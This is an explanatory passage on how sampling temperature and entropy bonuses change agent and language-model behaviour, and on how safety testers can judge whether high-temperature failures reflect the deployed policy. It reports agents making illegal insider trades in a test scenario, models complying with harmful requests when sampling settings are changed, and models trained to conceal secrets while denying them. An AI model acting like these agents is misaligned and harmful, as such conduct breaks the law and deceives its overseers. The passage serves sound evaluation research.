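The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) illustrates how noise during training changes an agent's route. In its section on Q-learning, an agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, and a cliff lies along the straight line between them. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. During training it takes the action it estimates to be best 90% of the time and a random one the other 10%. This noise is cruder than a temperature or an entropy bonus, but easier to follow.

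Q-learning values each step as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, so it learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls because of its random moves. SARSA values each step using the action the agent actually takes next, including random moves, so it learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. It scores better than Q-learning during training.

With four possible moves, a 10% chance of a random one gives a 2.5% chance of stepping towards the cliff on each square beside it. Along ten such squares, the chance of falling is about 22%. Each fall loses 100 points, so the agent loses about 22 points on average by walking beside the cliff, far more than it loses by taking the few extra steps of the longer route.

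The Q-learning agent shows how a noisy test can raise false alarms. Without random moves it never falls, so every fall in a noisy test comes from the noise. The falls are still informative if something in deployment could push the agent off its route, because they show that the route leaves no margin for error. A language-model agent running at T = 1 already acts with some randomness, so its true rate of dangerous actions may be tiny but not zero.

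SARSA illustrates the opposite problem. The agent rarely falls, so an observer may not notice that the shortest route runs beside a cliff. But if the developer gradually reduces the random moves to zero during training, both methods converge on the path along the edge. The finished agent then takes a route that its noisier earlier version had learned to avoid, so a test of the earlier version would have missed the danger.

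Unlike this fixed 10% noise, an entropy bonus lets the policy learn where to act randomly. At a weight of 0.5, a fully trained policy beside the cliff would step off with odds of around e^-200, and would act randomly mostly on squares where a wrong move loses a point or two. Raising the temperature after training adds randomness everywhere, including beside the cliff.

### When the bonus leads to a worse choice

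A policy that must act precisely in a dangerous state gives up entropy there. If the entropy bonus has a large enough weight, the policy scores higher on the objective by going elsewhere, even somewhere bad. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) build a task with this property in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. The agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, a tenth of the possible actions lead to a reward of 1 and the rest to −20. On the bad branch, every action leads to −1.

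An agent that acts precisely should take the good branch, which is worth 2 points more. But any action is acceptable on the bad branch, and at a weight of 1 the entropy bonus for having ten times as many acceptable actions is ln 10, or 2.3 points. This exceeds the 2-point difference in reward, so the best policy under the combined objective takes the bad branch nearly 60% of the time. In the experiment, soft actor-critic, which uses an entropy bonus, settled on the bad branch, while PPO, which Zhang and colleagues use as the comparison without maximum entropy, chose the good one. More training would not have helped soft actor-critic, because favoring the bad branch is optimal under its objective.

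They also prove that almost any task can contain such a trap, because they can add states at a chosen decision that leave the best ordinary policy unchanged but steer the entropy-trained policy towards any behaviour they like. The effect seems to matter outside toy problems too. In a simulation of a four-rotor drone following a path, soft actor-critic learned well with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics, while PPO succeeded. Flying the realistic drone requires precise actions at critical moments, and the bonus interferes with them.

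An entropy bonus can also make a policy more robust. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle that was absent during training. The policy trained without a bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with one used many routes and often got past. They also prove that maximizing reward plus entropy guarantees a certain level of performance across a range of changed conditions, and that this range grows with the policy's entropy. However, to get the guarantee for a given reward, the developer has to train on a more pessimistic version of that reward, and the robustness appears only when the bonus has a fairly large weight.

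This robustness is useful in a product, but it makes an agent trained with a large entropy bonus a poor substitute for testing how an ordinary agent fails when something goes wrong. The agent trained with the bonus has learned to cope with disturbances that would make the ordinary one fail.

### Entropy bonuses in language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning use an entropy bonus mainly to prevent entropy collapse, in which the model becomes nearly certain of every token and stops trying alternatives. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that training without a bonus raised the probability of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. A small positive bonus reduced this overconfidence. Collapse can also make a rare action even rarer, so a tester who raises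 the temperature starts from a lower probability.

The useful range of weights for the bonus is narrow. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. A weight of 0.001 had little effect on entropy. At 0.005, entropy rose so sharply that by the 40th training step the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer, previously concentrated on a few sensible words, were almost uniform across the whole vocabulary, and its answers were mostly meaningless.

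The main reason is the size of the vocabulary. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an Atari game offers about 10 actions, and a random one usually leaves the player able to continue. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, and a bonus on the entropy of the whole distribution moves probability to invalid tokens, much as a higher temperature does. The chance of a coherent answer then shrinks with length according to the same survival formula.

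Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B had a probability above one in a million. They argue that an entropy bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, because its gradient contains the logarithm of each token's probability, and that this pressure accumulates over every token of a long answer. In their training run, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.05 drove the policy to a uniform distribution.

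The claim about the least likely tokens needs some care because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the actual update also depends on how the network's parameters affect each probability. For a softmax policy, the entropy bonus pushes a token's logit up in proportion to −p × (ln p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the current entropy. In the example with 100,000 invalid tokens, the one-in-a-million dangerous token gets a push about 670 times as strong as any single invalid token, which would help a tester, but the invalid tokens as a group get about 150 times as much as the dangerous one. Since the network computes all its logits from shared parameters, an update also can't easily raise one logit without changing many others.

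*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) gives a theoretical limit on how far the entropy bonus can pull a policy away from the best reward. If only one answer is correct, the limit includes a term equal to the bonus's weight times the answer's length times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This term is also the bonus a model would receive for writing entirely at random. At a weight of 0.002, 3,072 random tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would earn a bonus of about 73, while a correct answer typically earns a reward of 1.

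That figure overstates the danger in practice, so the term is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Training programs often average the bonus over an answer's tokens, and many reward the entropy at each token the model reaches without rewarding it for reaching places with more options. A model trained this way still adapts to its own noise, as SARSA does, but has less incentive to seek out those places.

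### Longer answers and longer tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of output length directly by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, with different limits on the number of tokens it could write and bonus weights from 0.0001 to 0.01. The tasks were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

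On MATH, the two smaller bonus weights improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every weight reduced it at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, the smaller weights helped at a limit of 32 tokens, while a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points. At 512 tokens, the model got 64.12% right without a bonus and almost nothing right with a weight of 0.01, a drop of 64.1 points. Even a weight of 0.0001 no longer helped at that limit.

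One would expect this if invalid tokens ruin long answers, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. A higher token limit also allows longer chains of reasoning, which an unlucky but valid word could derail too. The results at long lengths also vary with the weight. With limits of 8,192 tokens on MATH and 512 on Countdown, a weight of 0.001 lowered the small model's score by less than a point on either task.

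In a long agent task, an entropy bonus is harder to confine to particular turns than a higher temperature is. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents on simulated science experiments and household chores that take 30 or more turns, with a reward only at the end. They gave early turns a larger bonus than late ones so that the agent would explore first and settle down later. The entropy of early and late turns hardly changed, because the same network makes all the decisions and a change meant for one turn affects the others. Sampling software, by contrast, can raise the temperature for a single command without changing it for the rest of the rollout.

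Xu and colleagues got better results by penalizing entropy that strayed too far from its average over earlier training steps. Adding their full method to PPO raised the average success rate from 38.4% to 96.8% on the science tasks, but only from 72.3% to 73.4% on the household tasks. A stable level of randomness can apparently help an agent learn long tasks, but the success rate doesn't measure whether the agent also does harm along the way.

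### Rewarding entropy only among plausible tokens

One remedy for the invalid tokens is to leave them out of the bonus, as Huang and colleagues do with Trust Region Entropy (TRE). At each step, TRE takes either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and rewards only the entropy of the result. If the set contains a single token, the bonus for that step is zero. The accuracy gains were small but consistent, as these figures for two sizes of Qwen2.5 show.

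| Training | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 57.04% | 64.12% | 73.52% | 72.38% |
| Bonus over all tokens | 56.64% | 63.20% | 73.66% | 72.60% |
| Bonus over the top two tokens | 58.26% | 66.28% | 74.29% | 74.76% |
| Bonus over the top 99% of probability | 58.28% | 66.96% | 74.27% | 75.30% |

Widening the set to cover 99.9% of the probability lowered the small model's Countdown score to 65.7%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to invalid tokens re-entering the set.

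Shen's method, AEnt, makes a much milder cut, dropping the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary. It also adjusts the bonus's weight during training to keep the entropy of the remaining tokens within a set range. In a synthetic task with 100,000 actions, the ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal but not when very few were, while the restricted bonus helped in both cases. On real mathematics problems the differences were modest. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 19.2% without a bonus, 16.7% with the ordinary one and 21.7% with AEnt. On the easier MATH-500 set, AEnt scored slightly below both.

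Jiang and colleagues restrict the entropy bonus in three ways. They compute entropy over only the most probable tokens, apply the bonus only at the most uncertain points of an answer, and steer entropy towards its level at the start of training instead of maximizing it. The third restriction mattered most. Without it, entropy rose too far even at a bonus weight of 0.0001, and average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%.

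All three groups measured accuracy on problems with checkable answers, except in one test where Huang and colleagues used a learned score for helpful replies. None counted dangerous actions, so we have to infer from the definitions how an entropy bonus and a higher temperature would affect them.

The restrictions that protect coherence also make it harder to discover a deletion that depends on one very unlikely token. If the backup has a probability of 99.99%, the set of tokens holding 99% of the probability contains only the backup, so TRE has no effect at that decision. The two-token version would include the deletion only if it ranked second, but according to Hu and colleagues' count, a one-in-a-million token in a real model ranks around fifth. AEnt would almost certainly include the deletion, but along with about 100,000 other tokens.

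Suppose instead that a deletion needs six wrong choices in a row, each with a probability of 10%. Each choice falls within the top 99%, so TRE rewards the model for making it more often wherever the task reward doesn't discourage it. If training raised each probability from 10% to 20%, the sequence would become 64 times as likely, going from one in a million to about one in 16,000, with no invalid tokens added.

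## What happened when researchers raised the temperature in safety tests?

In published tests, raising the temperature made some models misbehave more often and others slightly less often, and left a few unchanged. Most of these tests measured whether chat models refuse harmful requests. There is less evidence about agents, and the main agent experiment stopped at T = 1, so it never tested a distribution flatter than the one the model had learned.

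### An agent that could trade on inside information

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, reused a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) in which an AI agent that trades stocks for a company gets the chance to make an illegal trade on inside information. A scripted history of messages and actions leads up to the decision, and the test records whether the agent makes the trade in its next turn. Libert and colleagues ran each of seven models 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p switched off, for a total of about 23,000 runs. Six of the models fell into three patterns.

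| Model | Share of runs with an illegal trade |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, rising to 53.3% at T = 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, rising to about 30% from T = 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76% throughout, falling slightly as temperature rises |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | Zero or indistinguishable from zero throughout |

DeepSeek's rate of illegal trades rose tenfold between T = 0 and T = 0.6. A developer who runs DeepSeek at T = 0.6 in a product but tests it with greedy decoding, to get repeatable results, would therefore see illegal trades about a tenth as often in testing as in the product. No run went above T = 1, so the experiment measures how much misconduct a low temperature suppresses, but not what happens when sampling is flatter than the model's own distribution.

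Greedy decoding didn't give repeatable results in these tests. A model's 300 runs at T = 0 should all have ended the same way, but DeepSeek made the trade in about 16 runs and Qwen in about 5, probably because rounding changed a close choice somewhere in the turn. When Libert and colleagues repeated the 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature, the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and it varied at least as much at low temperatures as at high ones. Small differences between neighbouring temperatures therefore mean little, but a rise of 48 points is far too large to be noise.

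The odds rule for a single choice does not fit these curves. If the trade depended on one choice between two tokens, a 30% chance at T = 1 would shrink to about 6% at T = 0.3. Qwen made more than half of its total rise by T = 0.3, which puts it above 15% there. In a two-way choice, an option that starts below 50% also moves steadily towards 50% as the temperature rises, but DeepSeek's rate peaked and then fell. The decision more likely depends on many earlier tokens in the same turn. Even slight randomness in those tokens can change the model's reasoning and sometimes lead it to trade.

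Mistral's slight decline fits the rule better. Mistral made the trade in most runs, and a higher temperature takes probability away from the most likely option. Raising the temperature of an agent that usually behaves harmfully may therefore make it behave a little better.

The zero rates for three of the models are hard to interpret. These models may reliably avoid insider trading, or their training may have taught them to refuse this particular published scenario. To find out, Libert and colleagues changed the names, tools, formatting and wording, and ran 27,000 more trials on these models at T = 0.7. None produced an illegal trade. They acknowledge that this result doesn't separate the two explanations, because every version kept the structure of the original. It also doesn't rule out rare illegal trades, since 27,000 trials without one are consistent with an average rate of up to 1 in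 9,000. For the two closed models, a rate of zero at every temperature also can't show that the temperature setting took effect.

For the models that did make the trade, the wording of the scenario mattered more than the temperature. At T = 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B made the trade in none of the runs with some company names, but in 88.7% of runs in another version. DeepSeek's rate varied by 70.7 percentage points between versions, compared with 48 points across all temperatures tested. Raising the temperature on a single version of a scenario may well teach researchers less than running many versions at the ordinary temperature.

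Another experiment with agents found almost no effect of temperature, though it tested an even lower range. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how an agent's chance of adopting an opinion depends on how many of the agents around it hold that opinion. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, this relationship was nearly the same at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If each answer had been one token choice after a fixed prompt, lowering T from 0.5 to 0.1 would have multiplied the log-odds by five. Most of the variation in answers therefore probably came from something other than sampling, such as differences between prompts. The experiment measured stated opinions, so the result may not carry over to dangerous actions.

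### Refusals at temperatures up to 2

Experiments with chat models go to higher temperatures. Researchers typically give the model a harmful request and record whether it refuses. In an early and influential example, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that changing the sampling settings, including temperature, could make safety-trained open-weight models comply with harmful requests substantially more often.

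Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured the effect in more detail. They gave seven open-weight models 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. They first generated one greedy answer per prompt to see which prompts each model refused by default. They then sampled ten answers per prompt at T = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, each up to 128 tokens long. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate detector flagged degenerate text. For prompts that a model had refused greedily, each sampled answer could therefore count as a refusal, a coherent non-refusal or an unusable answer.

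All seven models ran with truncation, but the type of truncation mattered. With Llama-3.1-8B's default setting, a top-p of 0.9, the detector flagged 70.5% of its answers as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.0. Top-p fails in the same way in the 100,000-token example when the software applies it after raising the temperature. Howard and colleagues switched Llama to p-less sampling, a truncation method that adjusts its cut-off to the shape of the distribution, and the model's answers stayed coherent.

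At T = 2.0, the models still gave coherent refusals an average of 91.9% of the time on prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The rate ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on another. The remaining 8.1% includes unusable answers as well as compliant ones. The next table shows the share of greedily refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers.

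| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 roughly doubled the share for most models, but it raised Qwen2.5's by only about half and multiplied Llama's by five. Training may explain some of the difference, but so may the truncation settings, which varied from model to model.

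The T = 1.0 column matters as much to a tester as the T = 2.0 column. At T = 1.0, 3% to 17% of the prompts already had at least one non-refusal among ten answers. A tester who compared T = 2.0 only with greedy decoding would blame the higher temperature for many failures that ordinary sampling also produces.

Some non-refusals are improvements, because some of the prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous. The higher temperature weakened refusals, but it seldom turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. Howard and colleagues looked separately at prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, and at T = 2.0 only 0.7% to 1.4% of the answers to these prompts were harmful.

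Refusals seem to depend heavily on their first few words. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals under greedy decoding with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of its answers to refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these matched no known refusal opening, and the rest used a different refusal wording. Yet Qwen2.5 still refused coherently in 93% of cases on that set, so most answers that lost the usual opening must have ended as refusals.

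High-temperature testing suits an early decision like this unusually well because the model writes only a few tokens before making it. An agent may write thousands of tokens before it reaches a dangerous choice, so coherent 128-token answers at T = 2.0 are weak evidence that a long rollout would stay coherent at that temperature.

Howard and colleagues wanted to preserve refusals in products that run at a high temperature. Their method first generates the opening of a greedy answer. If the opening looks like a refusal, the user gets the greedy answer, and otherwise the model starts again at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals preserved at T = 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%. A tester should check whether a product uses this method, because raising the sampling temperature would then leave most of its refusals unchanged, and the test would be weak evidence of how firmly the model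 itself refuses.

### More varied answers, but not more compliance

A higher temperature can make a model less predictable without making it more compliant. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the share of requests whose five answers did not all receive the same label rose from 7.8% to 19.4% on average. But the rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%.

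Larsen suggests that answers at T = 1 may have been less coherent and so may have failed to engage with the request. This is possible, since the experiment used no truncation, but average compliance can also fall when every answer is coherent. When a model complies with a request under greedy decoding, added randomness can only turn some of its answers into partial answers or refusals, much as it reduced Mistral's illegal trades. With enough such requests, average compliance falls.

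Some of the label changes came from the judge. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5's answers to 81 requests received mixed labels, even though all five answers were identical for 9 of those requests. The rise in label changes with temperature is larger than this, but researchers who count such changes need to measure how often the judge labels the same answer differently.

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found much the same difference between single answers and many answers. Most of the researchers' work concerns prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, but they also sent 100 harmful requests, unaltered, to four models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores above 0.5 as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

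| Model | One answer, T = 0 | One answer, T = 1.0 | 1,000 answers, T = 0.7 | 1,000 answers, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 1% | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from a bad start | 0% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

With one answer per request, raising the temperature changed the number of requests that got a harmful answer by at most four in a hundred, and two of the models gave fewer harmful answers. With 1,000 answers per request, sampling at T = 1.0 produced harmful answers to more requests than sampling at T = 0.7 for three of the four models. Randomness spreads the failures over more requests, which a tester can see only by sampling each request many times.

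These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much extra sampling a higher temperature can replace. For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 100 answers per request at T = 0.7 turned up harmful answers to 44% of requests. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased this to 56%, while sampling ten times as many answers at T = 0.7 increased it to 61%. If the share grows steadily with the logarithm of the number of answers, raising the temperature had about the same effect as sampling five times as many answers. For Gemma, it had less effect than sampling twice as many.

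A fivefold gain is about what the odds rule gives for a single choice that a model makes once in 200 times at T = 0.7. A choice made once in a million times would become about 60 times as frequent at T = 1.0. The rule therefore suggests that raising the temperature reduces the number of samples needed by a larger factor for rarer failures, but an experiment with 1,000 answers per request is too small to confirm this.

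### One model, with and without truncation

Above T = 1, the two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B gave opposite results. Beyer and colleagues raised the model's temperature as far as 2.0 and found that harm peaked near T = 1.0, then dropped sharply as the answers became incoherent. In the data from Howard and colleagues, the share of refused prompts with a coherent non-refusal kept rising, from 3.2% at T = 1.0 to 15.6% at T = 2.0.

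The two groups used different prompts and scoring, but truncation is the most likely reason for their disagreement. Beyer and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary, while Howard and colleagues used p-less sampling after seeing the model collapse under top-p. La Rosa's results for this model fit that explanation. A statement such as "this model is safer at T = 2" is therefore incomplete without the truncation settings.

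Truncation makes high temperatures usable for finding failures that occur in a few percent of answers. But a strict cut-off would remove a one-in-a-million token, so Howard and colleagues' results may depend on non-refusals often beginning with ordinary words.

### Reasoning models

Many agents write out a long chain of reasoning before they act, so a higher temperature affects more tokens. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature of two such models, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, up to T = 1.2. They sampled five answers to each prompt, and a judge model assessed the reasoning and final answer together. As the temperature rose, the share of prompts for which all five answers were safe fell from 30% to below 20% for the smaller model. Changing the top-p and top-k settings made little difference.

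The share of prompts with five safe answers can fall even if harmful answers become no more common. Suppose a model always answers half of the prompts safely and never answers the other half safely. Half of its answers are safe, and half of the prompts get five safe answers. If extra randomness then gives it an even chance of answering each prompt safely, half of its answers are still safe, but only about 3% of prompts get five safe answers. The drop from 30% to below 20% therefore does not by itself establish that answers became less safe. Jiang and colleagues also plotted the share of individual answers that were safe, which does not have this problem, and they conclude that safety declined as the temperature rose.

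For a product with many users, though, the stricter measure may matter more. If a model is safe on average but unpredictable on every prompt, more of its users' requests can eventually get a harmful answer. Before comparing temperatures, a tester has to decide which of the two rates a safety claim refers to.

### How incoherent answers distort the results

An incoherent answer is neither a refusal nor useful to someone who wants to cause harm, so its effect on the results depends on how the judge scores it. Suppose a model gives 900 refusals and 100 harmful answers at T = 1. At T = 2, it gives 430 refusals, 70 harmful answers and 500 incoherent ones.

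| What counts as a failure | Failure rate at T = 1 | Failure rate at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything other than a refusal | 10% | 57% |
| Only harmful content | 10% | 7% |
| Only harmful content, leaving out incoherent answers | 10% | 14% |

Depending on the judge, the same answers could support the claim that a higher temperature destroys the model's safeguards or that it makes the model safer. Judges that lead to the first conclusion include programs that search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". SafeChain (Jiang et al.) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 272 answers from reasoning models. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels 70.2% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the best judge, the Llama-Guard model. Those answers were sampled at T = 0.6, and phrase matching would presumably do worse on garbled text.

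Leaving out the incoherent answers is better, but it still biases the results, because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long. If each token has a 0.5% chance of making the answer incoherent, a 30-token refusal stays coherent 86% of the time and a 400-token set of instructions only 13% of the time. The coherent answers therefore contain too many refusals, which makes the model look safer than it is. Howard and colleagues reduced this problem by stopping every answer at 128 tokens, which is long enough to show whether a model is refusing, but perhaps not whether its help would have worked.

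Judges also make mistakes on coherent text, and large samples increase their effect. Beyer and colleagues asked two people to check 400 answers that their judge had marked as harmful, all from attacks on the models rather than plain requests. The two people agreed with the judge on 59% of the greedy answers and 54% of the answers that were the only one flagged among many samples. The shares in the table for 1,000 answers are therefore probably too high at both temperatures, as in Angell and colleagues' experiment with 10,000. The difference between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0 is more trustworthy, unless the judge makes more mistakes at the higher temperature.

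Incoherence makes an agent's actions harder to score, as it does with text, even though actions have definite outcomes, such as whether a database still exists. If researchers look for a completed trade, as Libert and colleagues did, a garbled turn with no valid order counts as good behaviour. Conversely, a stray token in a file name can look like sabotage. A test at T = 2 would need to record how many rollouts became incoherent at each temperature and how many ended in harm.

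### Common failures and rare ones

These experiments measured only behaviour that occurs in at least a few answers per thousand, because their samples were too small to detect rarer actions. In the 100,000-token example, raising the temperature to T = 1.5 increases a dangerous token's probability from one in a million to about 9 in 100,000. A test of 300 runs would still have less than a 3% chance of sampling it even once. If the insider-trading experiment were repeated at T = 1.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet made no illegal trades, we would therefore learn little about its rare behaviour.

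The insider-trading experiment also skips the part of a rollout where a high temperature is likely to do the most damage. Every step before the agent's decision is scripted without errors, whereas a real agent would have to write those steps itself at the raised temperature. The survival formula suggests that temperature could have a much smaller effect on a full task than on a single scripted decision, or even the opposite effect.

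A more decisive experiment would start from a model whose rare behaviour the researchers already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with hidden facts in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained one model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it, and another to act on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that it had any. Because they had planted each secret, they could check whether a technique had uncovered it. The most effective techniques supplied the first words of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which requires no increase in temperature.

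Researchers could plant a rare action in an agent in the same way, at a rate of perhaps one in 100,000 decisions, which is common enough to measure at T = 1 with a large but feasible number of short runs. They could then raise the temperature and count how often the planted action appears in rollouts that are still coherent.

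## How can one tell whether the deployed policy would commit the same failure?

Suppose an agent tested at T = 1.5 deletes the customer database in a coherent rollout. Before acting on this result, the developer needs to know whether the deployed policy would commit the same failure. That could mean asking whether the deployed policy can delete the database at all, whether it would do so often enough to matter, or whether it would do so for the same reason. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

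### Possible, frequent, or caused in the same way

The easiest test is whether the deployed sampler could have produced the rollout. If the sampler uses truncation, the tester can check each token in the rollout to see whether truncation would remove it. If it would remove even one, the deployed agent can't reproduce that rollout, although it may still delete the database in a different one. Without truncation, softmax gives every token some probability, so every rollout is possible and the test rules out nothing.

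Whether the failure is frequent enough to matter depends on how much the agent is used. At a million tasks a day, a failure with a one-in-a-trillion chance per task happens about once in 2,700 years. To estimate that chance, the tester needs the combined probability of all the rollouts that end in a deletion. The probability of one exact rollout is not a substitute, because it is tiny even when each token is likely. If each token in a 500-token rollout had an 80% chance, the whole rollout had a probability of about 3 × 10^-49, and the deployed agent will almost certainly never write it again.

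The strictest standard requires the failure to have the same cause, so that the deployed policy reaches a similar situation and chooses to delete the database there. Suppose the rollouts at T = 1.5 delete the database because of garbled file names, while the deployed agent deletes it once in a million tasks because it mistakes an unfinished copy for a complete one. A developer who protects the agent against garbled file names would not prevent the deployed agent's failure.

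### Was the situation ordinary, and is the act likely there?

The deployed agent's failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of the chance that the agent reaches a situation multiplied by the chance that it does harm there. A plain average of the harm rates would generally give the wrong total, because it ignores how often the agent reaches each situation. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses a similar decomposition. In one of its agentic settings, 76.8% of runs ended in either a harmful action or a refusal, and 59.0% of those were harmful, for an overall rate of 45.3%.

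Raising the temperature changes both factors, so a tester has to check whether the situation was ordinary or produced by noise, and whether the harmful action is likely there at deployment temperature. The database agent can illustrate all four combinations of answers.

| | Deletion is likely there at deployment temperature | Deletion is unlikely there at deployment temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation | The copy stops at 98%, and the agent often treats it as complete and deletes the original | The agent is about to make a routine backup, and once in a million times it deletes the database instead |
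| Situation produced by noise | A stray token puts the real database on a clean-up list, and the agent's routine clean-up deletes it | A stray token garbles the agent's notes, and another unlikely token then begins a deletion |

The agent that deletes the original after an incomplete copy is the most urgent problem, and a high temperature was least necessary for finding it. If ordinary tests missed it, that is probably because none of their copies stopped early. Testing more interrupted copies would help more than adding randomness.

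High-temperature testing is meant to find actions like the one-in-a-million deletion during a routine backup, which the deployed policy can also take. But the tester can't use the frequency observed in the test as the deployed frequency. In the two-token example, it is a thousand times too high at T = 2.

The clean-up list is the easiest case to misread. Once the real database is on the list, the deployed agent will delete it almost every time, so the deletion looks like a habit even if the agent itself would rarely add that database to the list. How often the failure happens in use then depends almost entirely on whether something else, such as a careless user, can add it.

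The garbled notes cause harm only if a second accident also happens. If each accident has a one in a million chance, the chance of both is one in a trillion, and the tester can usually ignore the failure.

### The rewind-and-resample test

A tester can investigate both questions by rewinding a failed rollout to a point before the harmful action and continuing it many times at deployment temperature. The rest of the setup also has to match deployment. Libert and colleagues treat the model, the software around it, the sampling settings and the tools as one system to evaluate, since the same network can behave differently when any of the other parts changes.

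1. Score each token. The tester runs the recorded text through the deployed network and calculates the probability that the deployed sampler would have given each token the agent wrote.
2. Mark the steps that only the added randomness explains. These are tokens that deployment truncation would have removed, or that would have been extremely unlikely at deployment temperature.
3. Cut the rollout before the harmful action and restore the files, databases and other parts of the environment to their state at that moment.
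4. Continue from the cut many times at deployment temperature, with fresh random numbers each time, and count how many continuations end in the same harm.
5. Move the cut earlier and repeat until the rate drops. Then check whether the drop coincides with a marked step.

A low score doesn't prove that the temperature caused the failure, because ordinary rollouts also contain unlikely tokens. In the example with 100,000 invalid tokens, a rollout of 10,000 tokens contains about one invalid token at T = 1 and about 900 at T = 1.5. The tester also needs to score some ordinary rollouts to see how many unlikely tokens they usually contain.

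Noise can also accumulate without any single token standing out. Suppose a rollout contains 100 choices between an option with a 90% chance and one with a 10% chance. At T = 1 the agent takes the less likely option about 10 times, and at T = 1.5 about 19 times. None of those choices looks strange alone, but only about one ordinary rollout in 200 would contain 19 or more of them. A tester can detect this by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities and comparing the total with ordinary rollouts. (Importance weights, which compare a whole rollout's probability under the two samplers, raise further problems.)

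The cut should also come before the reasoning that led to the decision. If the cut comes after the agent has written that it will delete the old database, nearly every continuation will delete the database, which shows only that the agent does what it has just announced.

Moving the cut works because the harm rate before a step is the average of the harm rates after each possible step, weighted by how likely the deployed policy is to take each one. A step with probability q that leads to harm at rate r contributes q × r to the rate before it. The tester gets q from the token scores and r from the continuations, so they can estimate the contribution of a one-in-a-billion step without waiting for the deployed agent to take it.

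### An invented example

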